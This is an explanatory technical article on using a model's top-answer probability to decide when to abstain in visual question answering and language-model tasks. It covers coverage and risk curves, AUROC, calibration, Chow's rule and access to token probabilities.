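# Top-answer confidence as a signal for abstention: why it works on familiar questions and fails on unfamiliar ones

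## Abstaining on low confidence: the terms and measures

Visual question answering means answering a question about a picture. It can help blind people, many of whom already photograph things with their phones and ask about them. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents more than 31,000 such questions from a phone app called VizWiz. People asked what type of pills they were holding, when a product expired, or what temperature the oven was set to. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) points out that someone who can't see the pills probably can't check the answer either. A system that sometimes replies "I don't know" may be more useful to them than one that always answers.

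Machine-learning researchers use the term selective prediction for a setting where a model may answer or abstain on each question. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace the idea to Chow's papers from 1957 and 1970, which give the best abstention rule when all the relevant probabilities are known. In practice they aren't known, so the system needs some number that tends to be low when its answer is wrong. The simplest candidate is top-answer confidence, the probability a model gives its most likely answer. It works well on questions like those the model trained on, but much less well on unfamiliar questions or ones that people wrote to make models answer incorrectly.

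### From scores to a confidence

A model that picks from a fixed list of answers first computes a raw score for each one, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. For answer $k$ with logit $z_k$,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose someone photographs a shirt and asks what colour it is, and the model has three possible answers: green with a logit of 3, blue with 1 and grey with 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 23.8. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The model answers green, and its top-answer confidence is 0.844.

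The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of −7, −9 and −10 would give the same three values. The 0.844 therefore measures how far green's logit is above those of blue and grey. It gives no information about whether all three logits were unusually low, or whether the picture contains a shirt at all.

Top-answer confidence goes by several names. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) call it the maximum softmax probability in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) call it softmax response in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) call it MaxProb in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*.

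Models that write free text produce an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a new probability distribution over a huge vocabulary for each token. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) explains that these distributions must be reduced to one number before any threshold can apply. A common method is to multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, so two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Longer answers therefore tend to get lower scores.

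Top-answer confidence is appealing partly because it needs only black-box access, meaning use of a model through its inputs and outputs, without seeing its weights or internal features. Khan and Fu (2024) argue in *Consistency and Uncertainty* that raw confidence scores are likely to be the only such signal available for a commercial model. However, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) note in *SIEVES* that some companies' interfaces don't return token probabilities for their leading models, so even these scores may be unavailable.

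### Thresholds, coverage and risk

Under the abstention rule, the model answers when its confidence is at or above a chosen threshold and abstains otherwise. Khan and Fu use an equivalent rule: they subtract the confidence from one and abstain when the result is too high. The model could in principle output only a yes or no on whether to answer, but Rodriguez and Rohrbach object that nobody knows in advance how much risk a given user will tolerate. With a numerical score, each user can set the threshold to match their own tolerance.

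Coverage and risk describe the effect of a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. Risk is the error rate among the questions it answers, so abstentions don't count as errors. The table below lists ten invented questions in order of confidence. The last two columns give the coverage and risk when the threshold is set at each row's confidence.

| Top-answer confidence | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
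|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.90 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.85 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.75 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.65 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.55 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.45 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 0.40 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 0.20 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

With the threshold at 0.80, the system answers three of the ten questions and gets them all right, for 30% coverage and zero risk. At 0.50 it answers six with one mistake, for 60% coverage and 17% risk. At 0.35 it answers eight with two mistakes, for 80% coverage and 25% risk. If it has to answer all ten, it gets six right, so its base accuracy is 60%.

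The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. Risk usually falls as the threshold rises, but not at every step. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 discards two right answers and keeps the wrong answer with confidence 0.75, so risk rises from 17% to 25%. Such a rise means little with ten questions, but it would be a real defect if it persisted over thousands. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), confidence can be relied on only if error falls smoothly as the threshold rises.

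Researchers usually summarize the curve with one of two measures. One is the highest coverage available at a tolerable level of risk, which in the example is 60% for a user who accepts 20% risk and 30% for one who accepts 5%. The other is the area under the curve, which is the average risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. For the ten questions, it is about 0.19. Perfect sorting of the same answers would reduce it only to 0.11, because the four mistakes still count once the system answers everything.

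In visual question answering, an answer can be partly right. Ten people answer each question, and under the scoring that Whitehead and colleagues use, a model's answer earns full credit if at least four of the ten people gave it and partial credit if one to three did. Risk is the average shortfall from full credit.

### Counting pairs

The other standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it as a probability, which for abstention is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

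The six right and four wrong answers in the table make 24 pairs. The right answers at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 each beat all four wrong ones, for 12 wins. Those at 0.65 and 0.55 lose only to the mistake at 0.75, which adds six more. The one at 0.40 beats two. That makes 20 wins out of 24, an AUROC of 0.83. (A tie would count as half a win.)

AUROC and the risk-coverage curve can rank models differently, because only the curve depends directly on how often the model is wrong. A second model with 90% base accuracy and purely random confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5, yet its risk would be around 10% at any coverage, lower than the first model's 17% at 60% coverage. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) warns that a lower risk-coverage curve may therefore reflect a better model rather than a better confidence score. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*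 (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) still favours the area under the risk-coverage curve, because some confidence methods change the model itself, and a method can raise AUROC by making the model worse if the added mistakes are easy to spot.

Both complaints seem right, and which one matters depends on the comparison. When a model moves from familiar to unfamiliar questions, its base accuracy usually drops, which makes the risk-coverage curve worse even if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones just as well. AUROC is the better measure of whether that separation has worsened, but someone deciding whether to deploy the system still has to look at the risk.

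### Ranking is not calibration

Everything measured so far depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving every number in the first column of the table doesn't change that order, so the AUROC is still 0.83 and the risk-coverage curve stays the same. A threshold of 0.25 now produces the same abstentions that 0.50 did before.

The halving does ruin calibration, which is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8. If the model is calibrated, about 80 should be right. In the table, the average confidence before halving is 0.60, which matches the base accuracy. Halving lowers it to 0.30, but the model still gets 60% right.

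The usual summary is expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers. With two bins split at 0.5, the ten questions give an error of 0.07 before halving and 0.30 after.

A model can also be well calibrated but useless for abstention. If it gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.60, its calibration error on them would be zero, but there would be no reason to drop one question before another.

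Calibration still matters to anyone who fixes a threshold in advance. A system whose threshold was set at 0.50 before the halving would never answer afterwards, because its highest confidence would be 0.475. Halving preserves the ranking only because it applies equally to every question. If confidence is inflated on one kind of question but not another, wrong answers of the first kind move above right answers of the second. Kamath and colleagues likewise note that miscalibration on some questions but not others does imply a bad ranking.

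Temperature scaling, a common fix for miscalibration, divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out questions. It never changes which answer ranks first. Whitehead and colleagues leave it out of their experiments on the grounds that it also doesn't change the ranking between questions, but this is strictly true only when there are two possible answers. For example, a question with logits 3, 2.5 and −10 has a top-answer confidence of 0.62, and one with logits 3, 1.7 and 1.7 has a confidence of 0.65. Dividing all the logits by two changes these confidences to 0.56 and 0.49, reversing their order.

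### Familiar, unfamiliar and adversarial questions

A question is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the data the model was trained or tuned on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source. Neither label depends on how hard the question is for the model. Khan and Fu, for example, test models tuned on VQAv2, a large set of everyday questions about photographs. They treat other VQAv2 questions as in-distribution and use OK-VQA for OOD questions. Its questions are also about ordinary photographs, but answering them requires outside knowledge.

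OOD inputs vary a good deal. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier trained to tell apes from bears. A photograph of an ape from a breed missing from the training data is OOD, but "ape" is still the right answer and the classifier may well give it. A photograph of a meerkat or a house number is a more serious case, because neither "ape" nor "bear" is right.

An adversarial question is one that people wrote or selected because models get it wrong. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of these called AdVQA. Crowd workers looked at a photograph and typed questions to a strong model until it made a mistake. Other workers then checked that the model's answer was wrong and that the picture was necessary and sufficient for answering. For one photograph where the older dataset has "How many cats are in the image?", AdVQA has "What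 brand is the tv?". The questions are hard for models but fair to people, and *Trick Me If You Can* (2018) likewise requires that adversarial text questions break a particular system while humans can still answer them. This sense of "adversarial" differs from the one in which an attacker adds imperceptible noise to an image's pixels to change the model's output.

### Three tasks that look alike

A low confidence score could mean that the answer is probably wrong, that the input is unlike the training data, or that nobody could answer the question. Papers on abstention sometimes conflate these cases, and a method that detects one well may detect another poorly.

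In selective prediction, a system tries to predict its own errors, and it should abstain when its answer would be wrong. OOD detection determines only whether the input is foreign to the training data, regardless of the model's answer. If a classifier correctly labels an ape of an unfamiliar breed "ape", an OOD detector should flag the picture, but an error predictor should let it through. If the classifier mistakes a familiar bear for an ape, the error predictor should flag the picture and the OOD detector should let it through. Kamath and colleagues reject abstaining on all OOD questions as too conservative, since question-answering models often get a fair share of them right.

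Hendrycks and Gimpel already treated these as two problems, though they proposed top-answer confidence as a baseline for both. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) argues for two scores, each with its own threshold. The system first decides whether the input is familiar, and only then whether to trust the answer. Li and colleagues count every accepted OOD input as a failure. That makes sense for the meerkat, but it would penalise a correct answer to an unfamiliar question, which Kamath and colleagues count as a success.

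The remaining task is to recognise a question that nobody could answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, separates reasons to abstain that lie in the question from reasons that lie in what the model knows. VizWiz questions are about pictures taken by blind people, who can't check whether a label is in the frame or in focus, and crowd workers judged about 28% of the questions unanswerable from the picture. A model should also abstain if it would misread a sharp photograph of a pill bottle, even though any sighted person could answer the question.

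The two overlap, because any specific answer to an unanswerable question is an error. But "unanswerable" can be one of the answers on a model's list, as it is among the reference answers in VizWiz. A model that gives this answer for a blurred photograph, with a confidence of 0.95, is right and should not abstain.

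## Why the top answer's probability is a reasonable signal

If a model's probabilities were exactly right, the best rule would be to abstain whenever the top one fell below a threshold. Training tends to make the probabilities more accurate, at least on questions like those in the training data. The rule can still work when the probabilities are quite inaccurate, as long as the more reliable answers get higher scores. It also takes almost no extra computation.

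### The best rule when the probabilities are known

Say a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs $c$, somewhere between 0 and 1. Let $p$ be the true probability that the top answer is right. Answering then has an expected cost of $1-p$, while abstaining costs $c$ whatever the truth is. Answering is at least as cheap when $1-p \le c$, that is, when

$$p \ge 1-c.$$

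Any answer other than the top one is more likely to be wrong. Since the rule makes the choice with the lower expected loss on every question, no other rule can have a lower average loss.

Take $c = 0.2$, so that one wrong answer does as much harm as five abstentions and the threshold is 0.8. If the 0.844 for the green shirt is a true probability, the model should answer, because the expected harm is 0.156, compared with 0.2 for abstaining. On a blurrier photograph where green gets only 0.70, it should abstain, because over 100 such questions answering would do about 30 units of harm and abstaining 20. For someone asking about pills, $c$ might be 0.01, and then the top answer needs a probability of 0.99.

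The rule comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, such as the magnetic-ink numerals on cheques. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprints Chow's papers from 1957 and 1970. The 1957 paper allows any costs $w_m$ for a misreading, $w_r$ for a rejection and $w_c$ for a correct reading, provided that rejecting costs more than reading correctly and less than misreading. The threshold is then

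$$\frac{w_m - w_r}{w_m - w_c},$$

which equals $1-c$ for the costs above.

The formula also works for rewards. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tell language models in the prompt that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. Written as losses, these are −1, 1 and −0.4, so the threshold is 1.4 divided by 2, or 0.7. A model with accurate estimates of its chances would maximize its expected score by answering whenever it had at least a 70% chance of being right.

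Chow's 1957 paper also proves that no rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors. Chow's rule is therefore also best for a user who would rather fix how often the system abstains than set a penalty for abstaining. Each answer the system gives has at most a chance $c$ of being wrong, so the expected risk can't exceed $c$. Anyone can calculate the expected risk without knowing any of the right answers, by averaging $1-p$ over the questions the system answers. In the earlier table of ten invented questions, the six with confidence above 0.50 have an average confidence of 0.775, so the expected risk is 22.5%. The system actually got one of the six wrong, or 17%, which is about as close as six questions allow. In the 1970 paper, Chow suggested comparing the predicted and observed curves as a quick test of whether the assumed probabilities are accurate.

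People sometimes threshold two other summaries of the same probabilities. The margin is the gap between the top two. Entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is, and dividing it by its maximum puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{margin} = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}, \qquad \text{normalised entropy} = \frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k \log p_k}{\log n}.$$

Here $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two highest of the $n$ probabilities. All three measures rank questions in the same order when there are two possible answers, but they can disagree when there are five. Suppose one question has two options at 0.50 each, and another has one option at 0.50 and four at 0.125. Top-answer confidence is the same for both. The margin is 0 for the first and 0.375 for the second, which makes the second look safer, while the normalised entropy is 0.43 for the first and 0.86 for the second, which makes the first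 look safer. By Chow's rule they are equally risky, because the top answer to each is wrong half the time. Margin and entropy therefore add nothing if the probabilities are true, and can help only when the probabilities are wrong in a way that shows in the other answers' scores.

The derivation requires the true probabilities for the questions people actually ask, and it doesn't refer to training data. Chow acknowledged that designers seldom know the underlying distributions completely. A neural network estimates the probabilities, and the quality of its estimates depends on its training data.

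### Why training produces estimates of those probabilities

Most classifiers and language models learn by minimising cross-entropy. For each training example, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.303.

Suppose that for some kind of photograph and question, the recorded answer is "yes" in 70% of cases and "no" in 30%, and nothing in the input shows which it will be. If the model gives "yes" a probability $q$, its average loss is

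$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q).$$

This comes to 0.693 at $q=0.5$, 0.611 at $q=0.7$ and 0.765 at $q=0.9$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.7/q = 0.3/(1-q)$, so the minimum is at exactly $q=0.7$. The same holds for any number of answers. If the true probabilities are $p_k$ and the model outputs $q_k$, then

$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k + \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $q_k = p_k$ for every answer, so the expected loss is lowest only at that point. Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule, and as *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* notes, it makes reporting one's true beliefs the best strategy. Accuracy doesn't have this property. A model answers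 "yes" whether it gives "yes" a probability of 0.51, 0.70 or 0.99, and it is right equally often in each case, so training for accuracy alone would leave its confidence undetermined.

The training distribution comes in because the full loss is an average over training inputs:

$$L = \sum_x P_{\text{train}}(x)\left[-\sum_k p(k\mid x)\log q(k\mid x)\right].$$

An input that never occurs in training has $P_{\text{train}}(x)=0$, so the model's output for it doesn't affect the loss. A network may still generalise well and give such an input a sensible probability, but this argument is no reason to expect that it will.

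Even on familiar questions, the argument assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, and training that finds the minimum loss. Real datasets mostly contain each question once with one recorded answer, so the loss on that example keeps falling as the probability of that answer approaches 1. A large network can memorise these answers and assign them probabilities that are too high, and Guo and colleagues found that modern networks are overconfident.

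The probability a language model gives an answer may differ from the chance that the answer is correct. Cross-entropy training teaches the model how often each token comes next in its training text, so if most of that text repeats a popular myth, a perfectly trained model will give the myth a high probability. Companies also usually train chat models further with methods that reward preferred responses, which may not preserve the probabilities learned through cross-entropy. The argument is therefore strongest for a model tuned with cross-entropy on questions with checked answers, then tested on more questions from the same source.

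### When only the order is right

Suppose the model's score is an increasing function of the true probability $p$, $s=g(p)$. Answering when $s \ge g(1-c)$ then leads to the same decisions as Chow's rule. Finding the value of $g(1-c)$ usually means trying thresholds on labelled questions. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* builds on this idea with a "proper uncertainty score", which gives the best available trade-off between errors and abstentions as long as it ranks inputs by the classifier's expected loss.

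The raw scores of BLIP, a vision-language model that Khan and Fu tested, all fall between 0 and 0.07, so a threshold of 0.8 would make the system abstain on every question. Khan and Fu rescale the scores with a factor of 19.3 for VQAv2. They describe this as temperature scaling, but the rescaled values they report look like the raw scores roughly multiplied by that factor and capped at 1. Such a change preserves the order of the scores, except for ties at the cap. A threshold of 0.04 on BLIP's raw scores is equivalent to about 0.77 on the rescaled ones.

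As with the uneven inflation described earlier, this can fail when $g$ is not the same for every question. Suppose a score of 0.9 means an 80% chance of being right on familiar questions but 50% on unfamiliar ones. With $c=0.3$, the system should answer the familiar questions and abstain on the unfamiliar ones, but no single threshold can separate them because they have the same score.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds could help if a model were overconfident whenever it answered "yes", because the answer determines which threshold applies. They don't help much with unfamiliar questions unless the system can also detect which questions are unfamiliar.

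### Turning an output into one number

In a classifier with one output per answer, the confidence is the largest softmax probability. In the reading-comprehension model that Kamath and colleagues used, every stretch of text in the accompanying passage is a possible answer, so the candidates change with each question. The confidence is again the probability of the top candidate.

Models that write text need some other procedure, and the choice affects which questions get high scores. Khan and Fu give BLIP a fixed list $\mathcal{A}$ of the most frequent answers in each dataset and calculate the probability that the model would write each one, given the image $v$ and question $q$:

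$$\text{confidence} = \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\; p(a\mid v,q).$$

This turns an open question into a very large multiple-choice one. The highest-scoring answer on the list may differ from what the model would have written freely, and an answer missing from the list can never be chosen. The scores on the list also don't have to add up to 1, because the model spreads its probability over every string it could write.

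For ordinary multiple-choice questions, the model can reply with a single letter. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* takes the log probabilities $\ell_A$ to $\ell_E$ of the five letters as the first token of the reply and rescales them to add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j\in\{A,\dots,E\}} e^{\ell_j}}.$$

If the letters have probabilities of 0.60, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, they total 0.80, and rescaling raises the top one to 0.75. The remaining 0.20 belonged to other tokens, such as the first word of a full sentence. Rescaling makes the letters comparable but discards their original total. If all five probabilities were a hundred times smaller, the confidence would still be 0.75, even though the model would almost certainly write something other than a letter.

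For an answer of several tokens, multiplying their probabilities gives the chance of that exact wording, with the bias against long answers described earlier. Zong and colleagues use the geometric mean as one of their comparison methods:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. Compare a one-token answer at 0.80 with a four-token answer whose tokens each have 0.90. Multiplication gives 0.80 and 0.66, so the short answer ranks first. The geometric mean gives 0.80 and 0.90, so the long one does. Neither order is right in general. The geometric mean removes the automatic penalty for length, but it isn't the probability of anything, so Chow's $1-c$ has no direct meaning for it and only the argument from ordering applies. Easy tokens that merely format the answer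 can also raise it.

Paraphrase can make top-answer confidence too low for free text, whichever formula is used. Suppose someone asks a model what piece of furniture is in a photograph, and it gives "couch" 0.40, "sofa" 0.35 and "bed" 0.25. If these are true probabilities and either of the first two words would count as correct, answering "couch" has a 75% chance of being right. But with a threshold of 0.6, the system abstains because its top-answer confidence is only 0.40. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent answers would fix this, but it requires a way to decide which answers are equivalent. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem as long as no two options mean the same thing.

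### What it demands from the user

Khan and Fu list several further limits for someone with only black-box access to a commercial model. The training data is private, retraining is impossible, the provider may limit the number of queries, and its terms often forbid training on the model's outputs. They require an abstention method in this setting to work for any architecture and without the model's internal representations. It also shouldn't need a held-out validation set for calibration or a large number of the model's predictions to train a selection function, because each prediction costs money.

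Top-answer confidence meets all four requirements as a way to rank questions. Turning the ranking into a decision is harder because it requires a threshold. A user who trusts the probabilities can calculate the threshold from how bad a wrong answer is compared with an abstention, but this can fail badly, as it does with BLIP's scores. Otherwise the user needs some labelled questions, which the fourth requirement was partly meant to avoid. A small set may be enough to choose one threshold, but it must resemble the questions the system will receive.

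The usual alternatives to the top answer's probability require either repeated runs or a second model. Test-time dropout runs the model many times on the same question, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and measures confidence by the answer's average probability or by how much that probability varies. A learned selector is a second, smaller model that predicts whether the first one is right. Whitehead and colleagues give their selector the main model's internal representations of the picture and the question. Kamath and colleagues train theirs, which they call a calibrator, on the lengths of the passage and answer and the five highest output probabilities.

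| Method | Access needed | Runs of the main model per question | Labelled questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-answer confidence | Answer probabilities | 1 | None to rank, some to check a threshold |
| Dropout, as Kamath and colleagues ran it | Inside of the model | 30 | None to rank, some to check a threshold |
| Calibrator of Kamath and colleagues | Top five answer probabilities | 1 | 4,000, including those for tuning |
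| Selector of Whitehead and colleagues | Internal features | 1 | A held-out set for training the selector |

Methods that need more computation or labelled data can improve on top-answer confidence. Kamath and colleagues tested their model on an even mix of familiar questions and questions from another dataset. At 80% accuracy, the model could answer 48% of them using top-answer confidence, 57% by averaging over dropout runs, and 56% using the calibrator. The calibrator nearly matched dropout without needing 30 times the computation, but half of its labelled examples had to come from outside the model's training distribution. Top-answer confidence is a reasonable place to start because it takes so little computation, and a more demanding method is worth using only if it performs better.

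### When the provider doesn't return probabilities

All of this assumes that the user can see the probabilities. Companies that return them usually give natural logarithms, or "logprobs", so a value of −0.105 means a probability of 0.9. Whether a user can get them depends on the model and the interface, and can change from one week to the next.

According to OpenAI's reference page, *Create chat completion*, the supported settings differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A user in the developer-forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* reported that no reasoning model had offered log probabilities since o1-preview, OpenAI's first. By spring 2026, users in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, were getting log probabilities from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, though the requests they posted had reasoning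 switched off. Asking GPT-5.2 or 5.4 for two or more alternatives to each token produced a server error. A user later reported that GPT-5.4 could now return 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4-mini still failed.

The formula determines which of these gaps matter. Multiplying token probabilities or taking their geometric mean requires only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Rescaling over letters, margin, and entropy also need the probabilities of the alternatives.

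Access to token probabilities also varies for Google's models. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* obtained the 20 most likely tokens from Gemini 2.0 Flash through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. But in the forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting log probabilities from the same model through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface, and a reply confirmed that the interface didn't support them. Zong and colleagues could run their token-probability comparison on Llama 3, whose weights anyone can download, but not on GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

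A user who can't see the model's probabilities can ask the same question many times with random sampling switched on and count how often the most common answer appears. That answer's share of the samples is a direct estimate of its probability, and answers with the same meaning, such as "couch" and "sofa", are easy to group. But 20 samples take 20 times as much computation as one, and the estimate still has a standard error of about 0.09 when the true probability is 0.8. Other methods check whether the answer stays the same when the question is rephrased.

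A substitute that takes less computation is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number. Zong and colleagues found that this helped somewhat on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. Without special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of those answers were wrong. Keeping only the 56% of questions with the highest stated confidence reduced the error rate to 32%.

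The cross-entropy argument doesn't apply to a confidence that the model states as a number, which is a different signal from the top answer's probability. The stated number is generated text, and ordinary training on text rewards it for resembling what people write, whether or not it matches the model's accuracy. Stated confidences also tend to cluster at a few values. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs*, Gemini's clustered at values such as 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83 barely changed coverage, from 63.7% to 63.0%, but raising it to 0.92 cut coverage to 17.3%.

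## Why confidence separates right from wrong on familiar questions

People often picture confidence on familiar questions as a histogram with two humps, with right answers near 1 and wrong answers lower down. Such a distribution is bimodal, meaning that its density has two local peaks with a valley between them, although one peak may sit at the edge of the range. In a small sample, chance alone produces bumps, so the valley must be deeper than random variation would explain before it counts as evidence of two peaks.

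The picture combines the claim that the histogram of all the confidences has two humps and the claim that right and wrong answers each have their own hump, with the right answers at higher confidence. Either claim can be true without the other. The table shows two invented models that each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

| Confidence | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
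| Model A, right | 6 | 18 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Model A, wrong | 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Model A, all | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Model B, right | 0 | 0 | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| Model B, wrong | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, all | 10 | 30 | 35 | 20 | 5 |

Model A's confidences form two clear humps, but 60% of the answers in every bin are right, so abstaining below 0.6 halves the coverage and leaves the risk at 40%. If answers in the same bin count as ties, the AUROC is 0.5. Model B's confidences form a single hump, but every right answer is above 0.4 and every wrong one is below it. Abstaining below 0.4 gives 60% coverage with no mistakes, and the AUROC is 1.

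Confidence can therefore rank right answers above wrong ones without producing a bimodal histogram. The histogram's shape also depends on the model's base accuracy, which doesn't affect AUROC. If only 2% of a model's answers are wrong, they barely show in the histogram even if they all have a confidence of 0.3. Without knowing which answers are right, a reader can't tell from the histogram whether abstention will work.

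### Clear cases and unclear ones

The pattern comes from the way cross-entropy training treats different kinds of question. For a training example with recorded answer $y$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit $z_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln q_y)}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} q_k - 1 & \text{if } k = y,\\ q_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each training step moves against this derivative, raising the logit of the recorded answer in proportion to $1-q_y$ and lowering each other answer's logit in proportion to its probability.

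Suppose there are two possible answers. If every training photograph of a ripe banana comes with the answer "yellow", each step widens the gap between the "yellow" logit and the other one, and confidence climbs towards 1. In the earlier example where the answer is "yes" 70% of the time, the steps in the two directions cancel out at 0.7. For a rare kind of question, there may be too few steps to move confidence far. In a toy model where the two logits start equal and each example changes them by 0.1 times the derivative, five examples with the same answer raise its probability to 0.61, and a hundred raise it to 0.95. Real networks share weights between questions, so a rare question can also get high confidence because it resembles common ones.

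If a model answers 1,000 clear questions with a confidence of 0.98 and 1,000 unclear ones with a confidence of 0.55, and both confidences match its accuracy, it gets 20 of the clear questions wrong and 450 of the unclear ones. The unclear questions account for 96% of the mistakes, and confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80. But the model gets 550 of the unclear questions right, so abstaining on all of them would discard more right answers than wrong ones.

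If a calibrated model makes any mistakes, the confidences of its right and wrong answers must overlap, so its AUROC is below 1. Perfect separation would require the answers at each confidence to be all right or all wrong. Because calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, every confidence would then have to be 1 or 0. The top answer's probability is never 0, so every answer would need to have confidence 1 and be right.

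### The baseline from 2016

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how well top-answer confidence detects errors on test data from the same source as the training data. They used small image classifiers and several text models, including a very simple one that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

| Task | Answers wrong | AUROC | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
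| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 11.9% | 0.82 | 74% |

When models sorted news stories and newsgroup posts by subject, top-answer confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.91. When models labelled words by part of speech, the AUROC was 0.96 for newspaper text and 0.89 for tweets.

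Even good rankings like these produce many false alarms when mistakes are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of rejected answers that are wrong, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. For MNIST it is 48%, compared with 1.7% for rejecting answers at random. So the system would have read about half of the rejected digits correctly.

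The averages in the last column of the table don't alone establish that the softmax probability is misleading as a direct measure of confidence, although Hendrycks and Gimpel take them as a sign that it is. For example, a perfectly calibrated digit classifier could have a confidence of 1 on 88% of the images and 0.86 on the rest. It would misread 14% of the second group, or 1.7% of all images, and its wrong answers would have an average confidence of 86%. Its overall error rate and the average confidence of its wrong answers would match the real MNIST classifier's, and its AUROC would be 0.95.

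Guo and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They compared confidence with accuracy over all the answers, right and wrong, and found overconfidence. So a user who sets a threshold of 0.9 can't assume that 90% of the answers just above it are right, even if confidence ranks the answers well.

### Language models on multiple-choice questions

Language models can be much better calibrated than this before companies turn them into chat assistants. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic base models, which had only learned to predict text, with up to 52 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and used the probability of each option's letter as the model's confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated on questions about a wide range of subjects, including popular misconceptions.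 Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

The format mattered a lot. Lettered options avoid the paraphrase problem, and the model only has to compare a few concrete answers. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration became much worse, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. This is a bad sign for abstention because it means the model was poor at recognizing when every listed answer was wrong.

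Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, ran a similar test on 14 chat models. They gave each model about 21,000 multiple-choice questions in two wordings and recorded the probability of the letter it chose. Most models were clearly overconfident. The AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which got 29% of the questions right, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, which got 87% right.

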